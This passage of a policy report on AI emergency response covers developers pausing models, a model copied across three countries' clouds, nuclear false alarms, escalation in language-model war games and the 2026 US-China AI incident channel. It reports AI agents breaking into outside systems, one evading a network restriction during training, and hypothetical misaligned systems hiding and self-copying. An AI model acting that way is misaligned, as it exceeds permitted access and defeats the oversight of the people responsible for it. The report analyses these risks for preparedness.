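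Mengesha and colleagues cite the same study for almost the opposite point, that people built the response networks during these crises. Both readings are partly right. The Federal Reserve existed long before 2007, but after the crisis began it had to set up the particular lines for lending dollars to foreign central banks that other countries needed. It could do this quickly because it already had the money, the authority and the right contacts.

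For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes. The teams could advise on what a system is doing and help contain it. They would be least useful in an incident involving both the United States and China, because China is outside the institutes' network.

### Which capabilities would governments need?

To plan for AI emergencies, Mengesha and colleagues asked in the summer of 2026 which capabilities would be useful in many different emergencies, since nobody can say which one will happen. Governments usually rank dangers by how likely and severe they are instead.

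The scenarios belong to four threat classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, the team chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. The team used this method to avoid the bias in an older set of American planning scenarios, 12 of 15 of which concerned terrorism. The team acknowledges that the choice of features still influences which scenarios it finds.

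A "capability" is an action and its target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For each capability and scenario, raters first judge whether the capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others, each on a three-point scale.

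The team listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of those 13 were indispensable, so a government that buys only 11 of the 12 may gain very little. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or 28%. Even at 99% each, it would be 89%.

This result partly follows from the definitions. A capability counts as necessary if the response would fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it. If a government can contain a model only after finding it and identifying its owner, all three steps are necessary. Splitting the same work into more steps would raise the number of necessary capabilities without making the emergency harder to handle.

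The team then compared rules for choosing what to prepare. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them, including the "no-regret" rule, which selects whatever helps without doing severe harm. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting a model's deployment.

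The ratings are weak evidence because the researchers rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and say they treat the results as tentative. They also assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings don't show what any real country can do. They advise naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with developers, suppliers and allies already exist. This is sensible and takes little effort, though the confusion in British hospitals during WannaCry is better evidence for it than the ratings are.

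### National plans and exercises

Other researchers have studied fewer emergencies in more detail. RAND published an outline of a response plan for loss-of-control incidents in October 2025, and RAND Europe's report on the same subject covers detection, escalation and containment. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, examines whether US federal agencies could detect, prevent and respond to an AI system escaping control, the foreign theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons, and points out possible gaps. Mengesha and colleagues say that each of these studies covers only one type of threat, although *AI Emergency Preparedness* covers three. None of the studies compares as many scenarios as the pilot.

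American planners have mostly treated AI incidents as a branch of cybersecurity. The federal cybersecurity agency held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for responding to cyber incidents. This approach uses people who already know one another, but it is better suited to a network break-in than to a model that has escaped its developer's control.

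The British government tests its general readiness through a National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of its response capabilities in 2026. But its risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out what different departments would need to do in an AI emergency.

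The EU has a reserve of private cybersecurity specialists whom member states can call on after a large attack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. These arrangements deal with different parts of an emergency, and somebody would have to coordinate them.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. The country's emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and the official guidance on generative AI follows the same four phases. AI therefore fits into China's general emergency system, but Zhang and colleagues find that much of the technical detail is still missing.

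Public information suggests that governments are better at detecting risks than at coordinating a response. The World Internet Conference found fairly stable arrangements for detecting risks in 16 of 24 countries, for emergency response and recovery in about 40%, and for sharing information across borders and holding joint exercises in only seven. These figures would not include secret plans, but such plans would be of little help to foreign governments that need to know their role in a response.

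Mengesha proposes a registry to coordinate emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file what they would do in each. Officials could then notice, for example, that two hospitals planned to use the same backup supplier. Companies might have to deposit money, which they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

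Developers would probably resist, because a published plan reduces their freedom to decide later. The plans would also be useful to attackers, so Mengesha would let only the relevant organisations see them. Joint exercises would still be necessary, because a company's night staff may never have seen the plan it filed, even if the plan is good.

### Developers stop their own models

During the incidents of 2026, developers made the most important decisions about stopping AI systems. After finding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had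 halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

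Outsiders contributed mainly by finding and publishing facts. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on it in August. In September a US senator opened an investigation into OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could give outsiders a larger part in future responses. But the companies announced the pauses as their own decisions, and OpenAI said it would end the September pause when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

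A developer can stop its own training run without a court order or a meeting of ministers, which is a large advantage when hours matter, and it is well placed to know what to stop. But a developer that pauses loses money and time while its rivals continue, so it has a reason to pause too little or resume too soon. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Outsiders had no agreed test for judging the decision to restart, and the timing doesn't prove that it came too early, because the new failure may have had a different cause.

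Pauses of this kind also work only while the developer controls the computers on which the model runs.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer discovers that one of its unreleased models is running without authorisation on computers rented from cloud companies in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Its engineers don't yet know whether a thief or an AI agent copied the model.

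| Whom to call | What they could do | Their legal power | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three cloud companies | Suspend the accounts and preserve the evidence | Their contracts with the customer | They may not be able to verify the report, and the customer may sue if it is wrong |
| US investigators | Investigate the theft and obtain records | Criminal law and court orders | They have no direct authority in Germany or Singapore |
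| German prosecutors and cybersecurity officials | Secure the computers and trace the customer | A court order, or a prosecutor's own decision in urgent cases | They need to suspect a crime, and renting a computer is legal |
| Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Investigate and order repairs | The country's Cybersecurity Act | The law may not apply if the model has not attacked any computer |
| The EU's AI Office | Provide expertise and inform member states | The AI Act | Its powers mainly concern models that developers offer in the EU |

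The developer should call the cloud companies first. A direct call might take an hour, if the developer had the right number and the person who answered had permission to act. Suppose the developer instead told only its own government. That government would tell the other two, whose officials would look for a legal power and then call the local cloud company. If each of these four steps took six hours, the foreign copies would run for another day.

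The governments would still be needed if a cloud company refused to act, or if the customer had opened accounts elsewhere under other names. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, has a round-the-clock network that investigators in the United States and Germany can use to ask each other to preserve computer evidence. The treaty helps them find out who rented the computers, but it isn't a procedure for shutting down a model.

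American officials also lack a law written for this emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* identifies some older powers that might help the government oversee AI, including those over defence production, exports and international economic emergencies. The paper says a strong system of oversight would almost certainly require new legislation. Relying on the older powers could delay a response while lawyers argue over, for example, whether an export law applies to a computer inside the United States.

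Nobody is in charge of all three countries' responses. If the German company suspends its account in the morning and the Singaporean company waits until evening, whoever is behind the copies gets a warning. If all three companies delete everything at once, they may destroy the evidence investigators need to find a fourth copy. A coordinator would have to set a time, make sure each company preserved the evidence first, and decide when the search was over. The developer could coordinate the response by informal agreement, but foreign officials might not trust a company to declare its own emergency over.

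Governments and companies could settle much of this in advance. They could name a coordinator, such as a cybersecurity agency in the developer's home country, and keep a list of contacts who can suspend an account at night. The nuclear convention's liability rule would also help. If the developer or its government promised to cover the losses from a mistaken suspension, a cloud company would have less reason to wait. These measures would not apply to a fourth copy in a country outside the arrangement. If that country were China, American officials could report the copy through the new incident channel, but they would have to rely on the Chinese government to stop it.

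### When a response comes too late

Maas and Villalobos object that an international response may come too late if a *misaligned* system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is already in use. A response may also come too late once somebody has published a dangerous model's *weights*, the numbers that anyone with suitable computers needs to run it.

Speed helps only if responders can work about as fast as the problem grows. Suppose ten unauthorised copies are running and their number keeps doubling until responders stop them all at once.

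| The copies double every | Copies after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 6 hours | 11 | 20 | 160 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | About 41,000 | More than the world's computers could run |

If the copies double every day, responding within either six or 24 hours leaves few enough to find. If they double every six hours, cutting the response time from 24 hours to six reduces the number of copies from 160 to 20, which may determine whether a handful of cloud companies can deal with them. If they double every thirty minutes, only a response within an hour or so has much chance, and no international meeting could be arranged that quickly. Real growth would slow as the copies ran out of money or suitable computers, because the most capable models need expensive chips. Governments therefore have more time than the last row suggests, but nobody knows how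 much more.

The objection is weakest for a system running on its developer's own computers, because the developer can shut it down. It is also weak for a few copies in rented data centres, if someone notices them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own computers, and most of the delay came from finding out whose agents they were.

A system that many hospitals and banks depend on is harder to shut down, even if everyone knows where it is running, because officials may delay for fear of the damage a shutdown would do. Preparation helps if users have practised switching to a fallback, such as an older model or paper forms. Without a fallback, officials may still hesitate even if the warning comes sooner.

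The objection is strongest for a misaligned system that can hide what it is doing and has copies in unknown locations. Responders cannot begin until they know there is an emergency, and they cannot be sure when it is over. If the system also planned better than they did, rehearsed procedures might not help much. No real incident has tested this case, so it is too early to be confident either way.

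Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, because people who have downloaded them can keep them whatever the developer or a government decides. But the danger from a model may depend on weaknesses that others can repair. WannaCry spread using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, which hackers had published in April 2017. Nobody could take the tool back, but computers with Microsoft's fix were safe from it. A published model that is good at finding software flaws might call for a similar response, with governments helping suppliers find and fix the most important flaws first.

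Protecting a population from a biological weapon takes longer than updating software, because vaccines against a new disease take months to develop and distribute. If a model's published weights gave many people serious help in making such a disease, a response could reduce deaths but would come too late to prevent the attack. Testing the model before publishing its weights matters far more in that case.

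Zhang and colleagues conclude that prevention deserves more attention, and compare it to building with fire-resistant materials instead of adding fire escapes. Mengesha agrees that prevention is essential but doubts that it can be perfect. If safeguards work 99% of the time and face 100 independent challenges in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If most of those failures would be small enough to contain, it is worth preparing to respond to them as well.

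## Keeping an incident from becoming a war

Even if engineers stop a runaway AI agent within an hour, officers in another country may already have mistaken its break-in for the start of an attack. *Inadvertent escalation* is a slide towards war that neither side chose, caused by misread actions or events. The table distinguishes it from three other ways governments can end up fighting.

| | What happens | Did a leader decide to use force? |
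|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | A technical fault fires a weapon | No |
| Unauthorised use | Somebody fires a weapon without permission | No |
| Deliberate escalation | A government increases the violence because it expects to gain | Yes |
| Inadvertent escalation | A government strikes because it wrongly believes that it is under attack or soon will be | Yes, by mistake |

An accidental launch can lead to inadvertent escalation if the other country mistakes it for an attack and retaliates. Escalation can also be partly deliberate and partly inadvertent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a government can put pressure on an opponent by deliberately creating a risk of war that neither of them fully controls, even though it doesn't want the war.

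The political scientist Barry Posen uses the term more narrowly in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which is about how an ordinary war could turn nuclear. An air force that bombs radars to protect its planes may also disable the system its enemy uses to detect nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders can't tell whether that was the purpose, and may decide to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them. An AI agent that got into a warning system's computers could cause the same fear in peacetime, even if it was only looking for a password.

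### Why a government might strike by mistake

Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may realise this, so each has a reason to fire first.

An incident can become a war when it is ambiguous, there is little time to investigate, the side that strikes second expects to lose more, and neither side has a way of asking the other that it trusts. Suppose that a country would lose 100 in a war if the enemy struck first, 60 if the country itself struck first, and nothing if there were peace. If *p* is the probability that the enemy is attacking, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. The loss from striking is 60 whatever the enemy intended, so striking is the better choice only if *p* is above 60%.

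Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to 9%, and the leaders should wait. In a crisis, when the chance might already be 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to 91%, and the leaders would strike.

The advantage of striking first matters as much as the alarm. If striking first meant a loss of only 5, the threshold would drop to 5%, and even the quiet-day alarm would be enough to justify a strike. Governments can therefore reduce the danger both by improving their warning systems and by protecting their forces well enough that they can safely wait. They also need a way to find out what set off an alarm.

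### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and concluded within about six minutes that there were no missiles.

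On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he was not certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The system had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. The timing was dangerous because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

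On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. President Yeltsin's aides reportedly opened the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The alarm ended when the rocket turned out to be heading away from Russia. Some specialists think later accounts exaggerated the danger.

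As far as is publicly known, nobody resolved any of these alarms by asking the other side. People relied on a second source of data or on their own sense of what a real attack would look like. The three cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude alarms that governments kept secret and because few people would have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war.

### Hotlines, rules and routine messages

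During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried written messages by teleprinter rather than phone calls, and each side wrote in its own language. Text gave translators more time and left less room for a careless remark. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States used the link to explain to the Soviet Union why American planes were flying towards the area.

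The hotline let leaders talk but did not require them to report anything. In the accidents agreement of 1971, each side promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems or interference with those systems. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version of that last rule would require a government to have a runaway agent stopped, as well as report it.

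The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet crews, who had been shadowing and harassing each other and whose ships sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and signal what they were about to do, and it barred them from pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail.

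In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres mostly pass on routine notices, for example of missile tests. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty before Russia stopped taking part in 2023. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used them for this purpose in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

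The best data on the effect of these measures are counts of naval incidents. Commonly cited American figures show more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in 1982–83. Relations were improving when the two navies signed the agreement, which may explain part of the fall. But relations were very bad again by 1983, so the agreement probably also helped.

In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their forces, but the record since then is less encouraging. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American surveillance flights near its coast. Rules seem to work better when each side accepts the other's right to be there.

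Nobody can count the wars that a hotline prevented, and there have been too few crises to compare those with a hotline to those without. Governments also tend to sign hotline agreements after a scare or when relations are improving, and either could make them more careful anyway. The main evidence for the 1963 line is therefore episodes like that of the *Liberty*, in which a quick explanation plainly removed a reason for suspicion.

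### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Both governments have had trouble using such links during crises.

| Year | Event | What happened to communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American planes bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin does not take President Clinton's call for about a week |
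| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | American officials cannot get an answer for hours |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels talks between commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines a call from his American counterpart |

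Chinese officials may have needed time to agree on a position before anyone could speak. They also used silence as a protest. China has long objected to American surveillance flights near its coast, and from that point of view a crisis line makes it safer for the flights to continue. Most of the talks China cancelled in 2022 resumed after a summit in November 2023.

Someone must therefore have permission, before a crisis begins, to answer the telephone. This is easier to arrange for a duty officer who passes on technical facts than for a defence minister, because a minister's decision to answer is itself a political message.

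### How AI could make misreading more likely

Military staff use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets faster than people could. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He fears that commanders will rely on a machine's recommendations under pressure. Petrov had a few minutes to question the warning on his screen, but an officer whose opponent reacts in seconds may not feel free to wait that long. Liao also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start a war, so the size of this risk is hard to judge.

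AI also makes it harder to tell whether an act was intentional. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that personal records had been exposed. Australia is an American ally, but if the computers had belonged to the Chinese government, the US government might really have been unable to explain the break-in.

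Similar systems on both sides could make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when language models err on the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer. If two armed forces used related models to interpret each other's movements, both might see hostile intent in the same harmless exercise, and there would be no disagreement to prompt a second look. Their systems could also react to each other in a loop, as trading programs did in the flash crash of May 2010.

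Some uses of AI should help. A program that compared satellite and radar data could have shown Petrov more quickly that radar did not confirm the launch. The benefit depends largely on whether a government uses the time it saves to check the evidence or to act sooner.

### Language models in crisis games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 kinds of action for each country, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden jumps, and a few games included nuclear strikes. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most extreme.

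Those models are now several generations old, and the study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and teams of experts simulated by language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models agreed broadly but differed on many individual actions. The characters assigned to the models also had little effect, and simulated teams of strict pacifists behaved much like teams of aggressive sociopaths.

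In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. Many also gave more cautious advice for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Two governments that bought the same model might therefore get different advice in the same position.

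The most alarming results come from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a signal and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes made an action harsher than the model had chosen. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply in games with one.

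Twenty-one games are a small sample, and all were simulations in which nobody could die. The models may have treated them as fiction, where nuclear crises usually escalate. The scenario and the available actions also matter, because models given a list that includes a nuclear option may use it more readily than a leader who would face the consequences. The experiments are a poor guide to what a real government would do with AI advice, but they are much better evidence that a model's behaviour can change with its version, instructions or deadline, which is a good reason not to let it act alone.

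### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an *International Autonomous Incidents Agreement*, modeled on the naval agreement of 1972, in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Governments would agree on how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near other countries' forces, and on how to deal with an encounter that went wrong. Lauren Kahn argued for a similar agreement in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023).

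Suppose an uncrewed ship turns suddenly towards a foreign destroyer. The destroyer's captain would normally radio the other captain to ask what he was doing, but here there may be nobody to answer. The crew would have to guess whether the ship turned because of an order, a fault or its program's reaction to the destroyer. Rules could set in advance which vessel gives way and how close an uncrewed ship may come, and a named officer ashore could answer questions about the ship.

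A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would require inspectors to check code that armies keep secret. An incidents agreement would leave the weapons in service and regulate their encounters, and each side could see most breaches from its own ships, as the US and Soviet navies could after their 1972 agreement. A ban would also not stop two unarmed drones from colliding, though its supporters may object that an incidents agreement would make autonomous weapons look acceptable.

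The proposal suits machines that meet at sea or in the air much better than it suits software. A software agent inside a foreign network cannot keep a safe distance, and people who find it may not know which country it came from. Governments need a separate way to tell each other about such agents.

### The September agreement

The incident channel between the United States and China came out of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026, as The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of that round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

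*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. Both governments confirmed the line on 26 September, the day after the state visit ended. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

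The Chinese foreign ministry's text says the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It also includes a "China-US AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, said the next round would be in November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House statement was similar but used "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", and said the leaders had agreed on that wording. The American name for the talks is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

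The different names could matter later. A careless agent that breaks into a hospital needn't be very intelligent, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting the break-in could argue that a channel for "super intelligence" did not cover it. Nobody has yet published a definition under either name.

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said the talks should protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings. The two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he expected to discuss this, and rules for testing models, during the Asia-Pacific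 summit in Shenzhen. He also wanted the two sides to compare ways to test models before release and to keep human judgement "firmly in command". EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing or human judgement.

### Shenzhen

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military AI. According to *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026), he said the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase covers every military decision AI makes, but the second covers only major actions, so it is unclear how broad the understanding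 is.

The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA found that no written statement from the meeting contained the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance.

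Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more, but it is much harder to apply. Launching a nuclear missile is one clear decision, whereas a drone campaign may involve thousands of small ones. If an officer approved a list of 200 targets in a minute because a program recommended them, a human would have been involved in every strike, but the officer would have had little chance to doubt the program the way Petrov doubted his warning system.

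The two armed forces held their own talks that month. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for encounters and agree on subjects for 2027, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* reports that talks between senior commanders had resumed after a two-year freeze. An American and a Chinese commander had met in Canada in September. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

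It is less clear whether the AI dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the agreed date. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By early December, no news outlet had reported that it had happened. It may have been held quietly or been delayed.

Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, so the summit had not changed the channel by early December. Trump had told journalists that China would be represented in some form, but did not name anyone, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), a Romanian news report.

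### What the channel still lacked

Public statements didn't say which incidents the governments should report, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count as an incident.

Experts interviewed by VOA expected different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, the governments would hear of more near misses but would also exchange many more messages. They could use both triggers by reporting minor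 break-ins in a weekly summary and serious ones immediately.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She said that an incident in nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Most other incidents don't need to reach them. Triolo suggested a dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutes. These staff could discuss technical evidence, such as a log file, at any hour without committing their presidents to anything.

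The governments must also learn about incidents from their own companies, which requires domestic reporting rules that neither country yet has in a suitable form. Alerts also need follow-up, and the simplest duties would be to confirm receipt, keep the evidence, say within a few hours whether the system has stopped, and correct mistakes.

Another weakness is that the channel is part of the trade talks. Bessent and He are close to their presidents, which helped them reach an agreement quickly. But if the governments suspended their trade talks, the AI talks might stop as well, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. The military crisis talks would be better suited to incidents that might look like an attack, although China has suspended military talks before.

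### Three incidents

Suppose an American company's agent shuts down a hospital in Chengdu while trying to finish a routine task. The channel should work best in a case like this, because both governments want the agent to stop and neither has much to gain from lying. The Americans could send the time, the addresses the agent was using and the steps for removing it. But they can only send what the company has noticed. In July OpenAI identified its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. So the first message might be a question from China, and the Americans would need a duty to search for the answer as well as to volunteer information.

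Suppose instead that a criminal group uses a Chinese model to rob American banks. The group may work from a third country, and if it has downloaded the model, nobody in Beijing can switch it off. The channel could still help the two governments compare evidence and establish that neither ordered the attack. American officials might hesitate to show how they traced the group, because that could reveal their intelligence methods. Criminals also use AI too often for the governments to send an alert about every case. The channel would stay usable if alerts were reserved for attacks that cause a set level of harm, such as the failure of several banks' payment systems.

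In the last case, a government attacks a rival's power grid with an AI agent, then falsely reports that the agent escaped and that engineers are working to stop it. The message might lead the victim to delay its defence, in which case the channel would help the attacker. The victim should disconnect the affected systems regardless of the message, and consider it only as evidence when deciding whether to retaliate.

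### Can the messages be trusted?

A government can ignore a channel, as China has done, or lie on it. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly called untrue. A simple denial is weak evidence because an innocent government and a guilty one would both send it. Further confirmations do not make it more credible, and even between honest partners they cannot remove every doubt.

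An answer is more useful if the receiver can check it. In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis raised the probability of an attack to 91%, and leaders would strike if it exceeded 60%. Suppose they ask for an explanation, and an innocent government can give a convincing one 90% of the time.

| How often an attacker could fake a convincing answer | Probability of an attack after a convincing answer |
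|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% |

If attackers could fake an answer half the time, the leaders would strike despite receiving one, but if fakes worked only one time in ten, the same answer would be just enough to make them wait.

Silence has the opposite effect. If attackers can fake an answer 10% of the time and no convincing answer arrives, the probability of an attack rises to 99%. An unanswered line can therefore be more dangerous than no line at all if people expect it to work. A government that cuts off contact in protest may be taking a greater risk than it realises.

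Routinely exchanging reports is the best available way to make fake ones harder to pass off. Kelly and colleagues argue that the United States and China need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. If staff have exchanged hundreds of reports about minor incidents, they know what an honest first report looks like, how long an answer normally takes and how often the other side has had to correct itself. They can also compare each report with what their own companies and security agencies saw. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers built up such a record with their missile notices.

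A government could still report many small incidents truthfully so that others would believe it when it lied about a large one. Its record of honest reports gives some protection, because the lie would have to match their style and detail and pass the same checks. The record gives less protection if the government designs an attack to look like an accident, because the logs would be real and would show an agent exceeding its instructions. The victim could check that the agent had stopped and what it had damaged, but might never learn whether someone had released it on purpose.

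## Who should carry out these functions

The incident channel between the United States and China connects only those two governments, so it would not help Peru if a Californian developer's AI agent broke into a hospital in Lima. Giving every pair of the world's roughly 195 states its own line would take 195 × 194 / 2 = 18,915 lines. Connecting each state to a central desk would take only 195, but every state would then depend on that desk.

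### The argument for a new body

The argument for a new international body has four premises:

1. Some AI incidents will cross borders faster than governments can improvise a response.
2. Existing bodies each see only part of such an incident.
3. Governments and companies would give a standing body the information, access and money it needs.
4. The body would do more good than harm.

Someone can agree there is a need and still reject the proposal because they think nobody would cooperate or the body would be dangerous.

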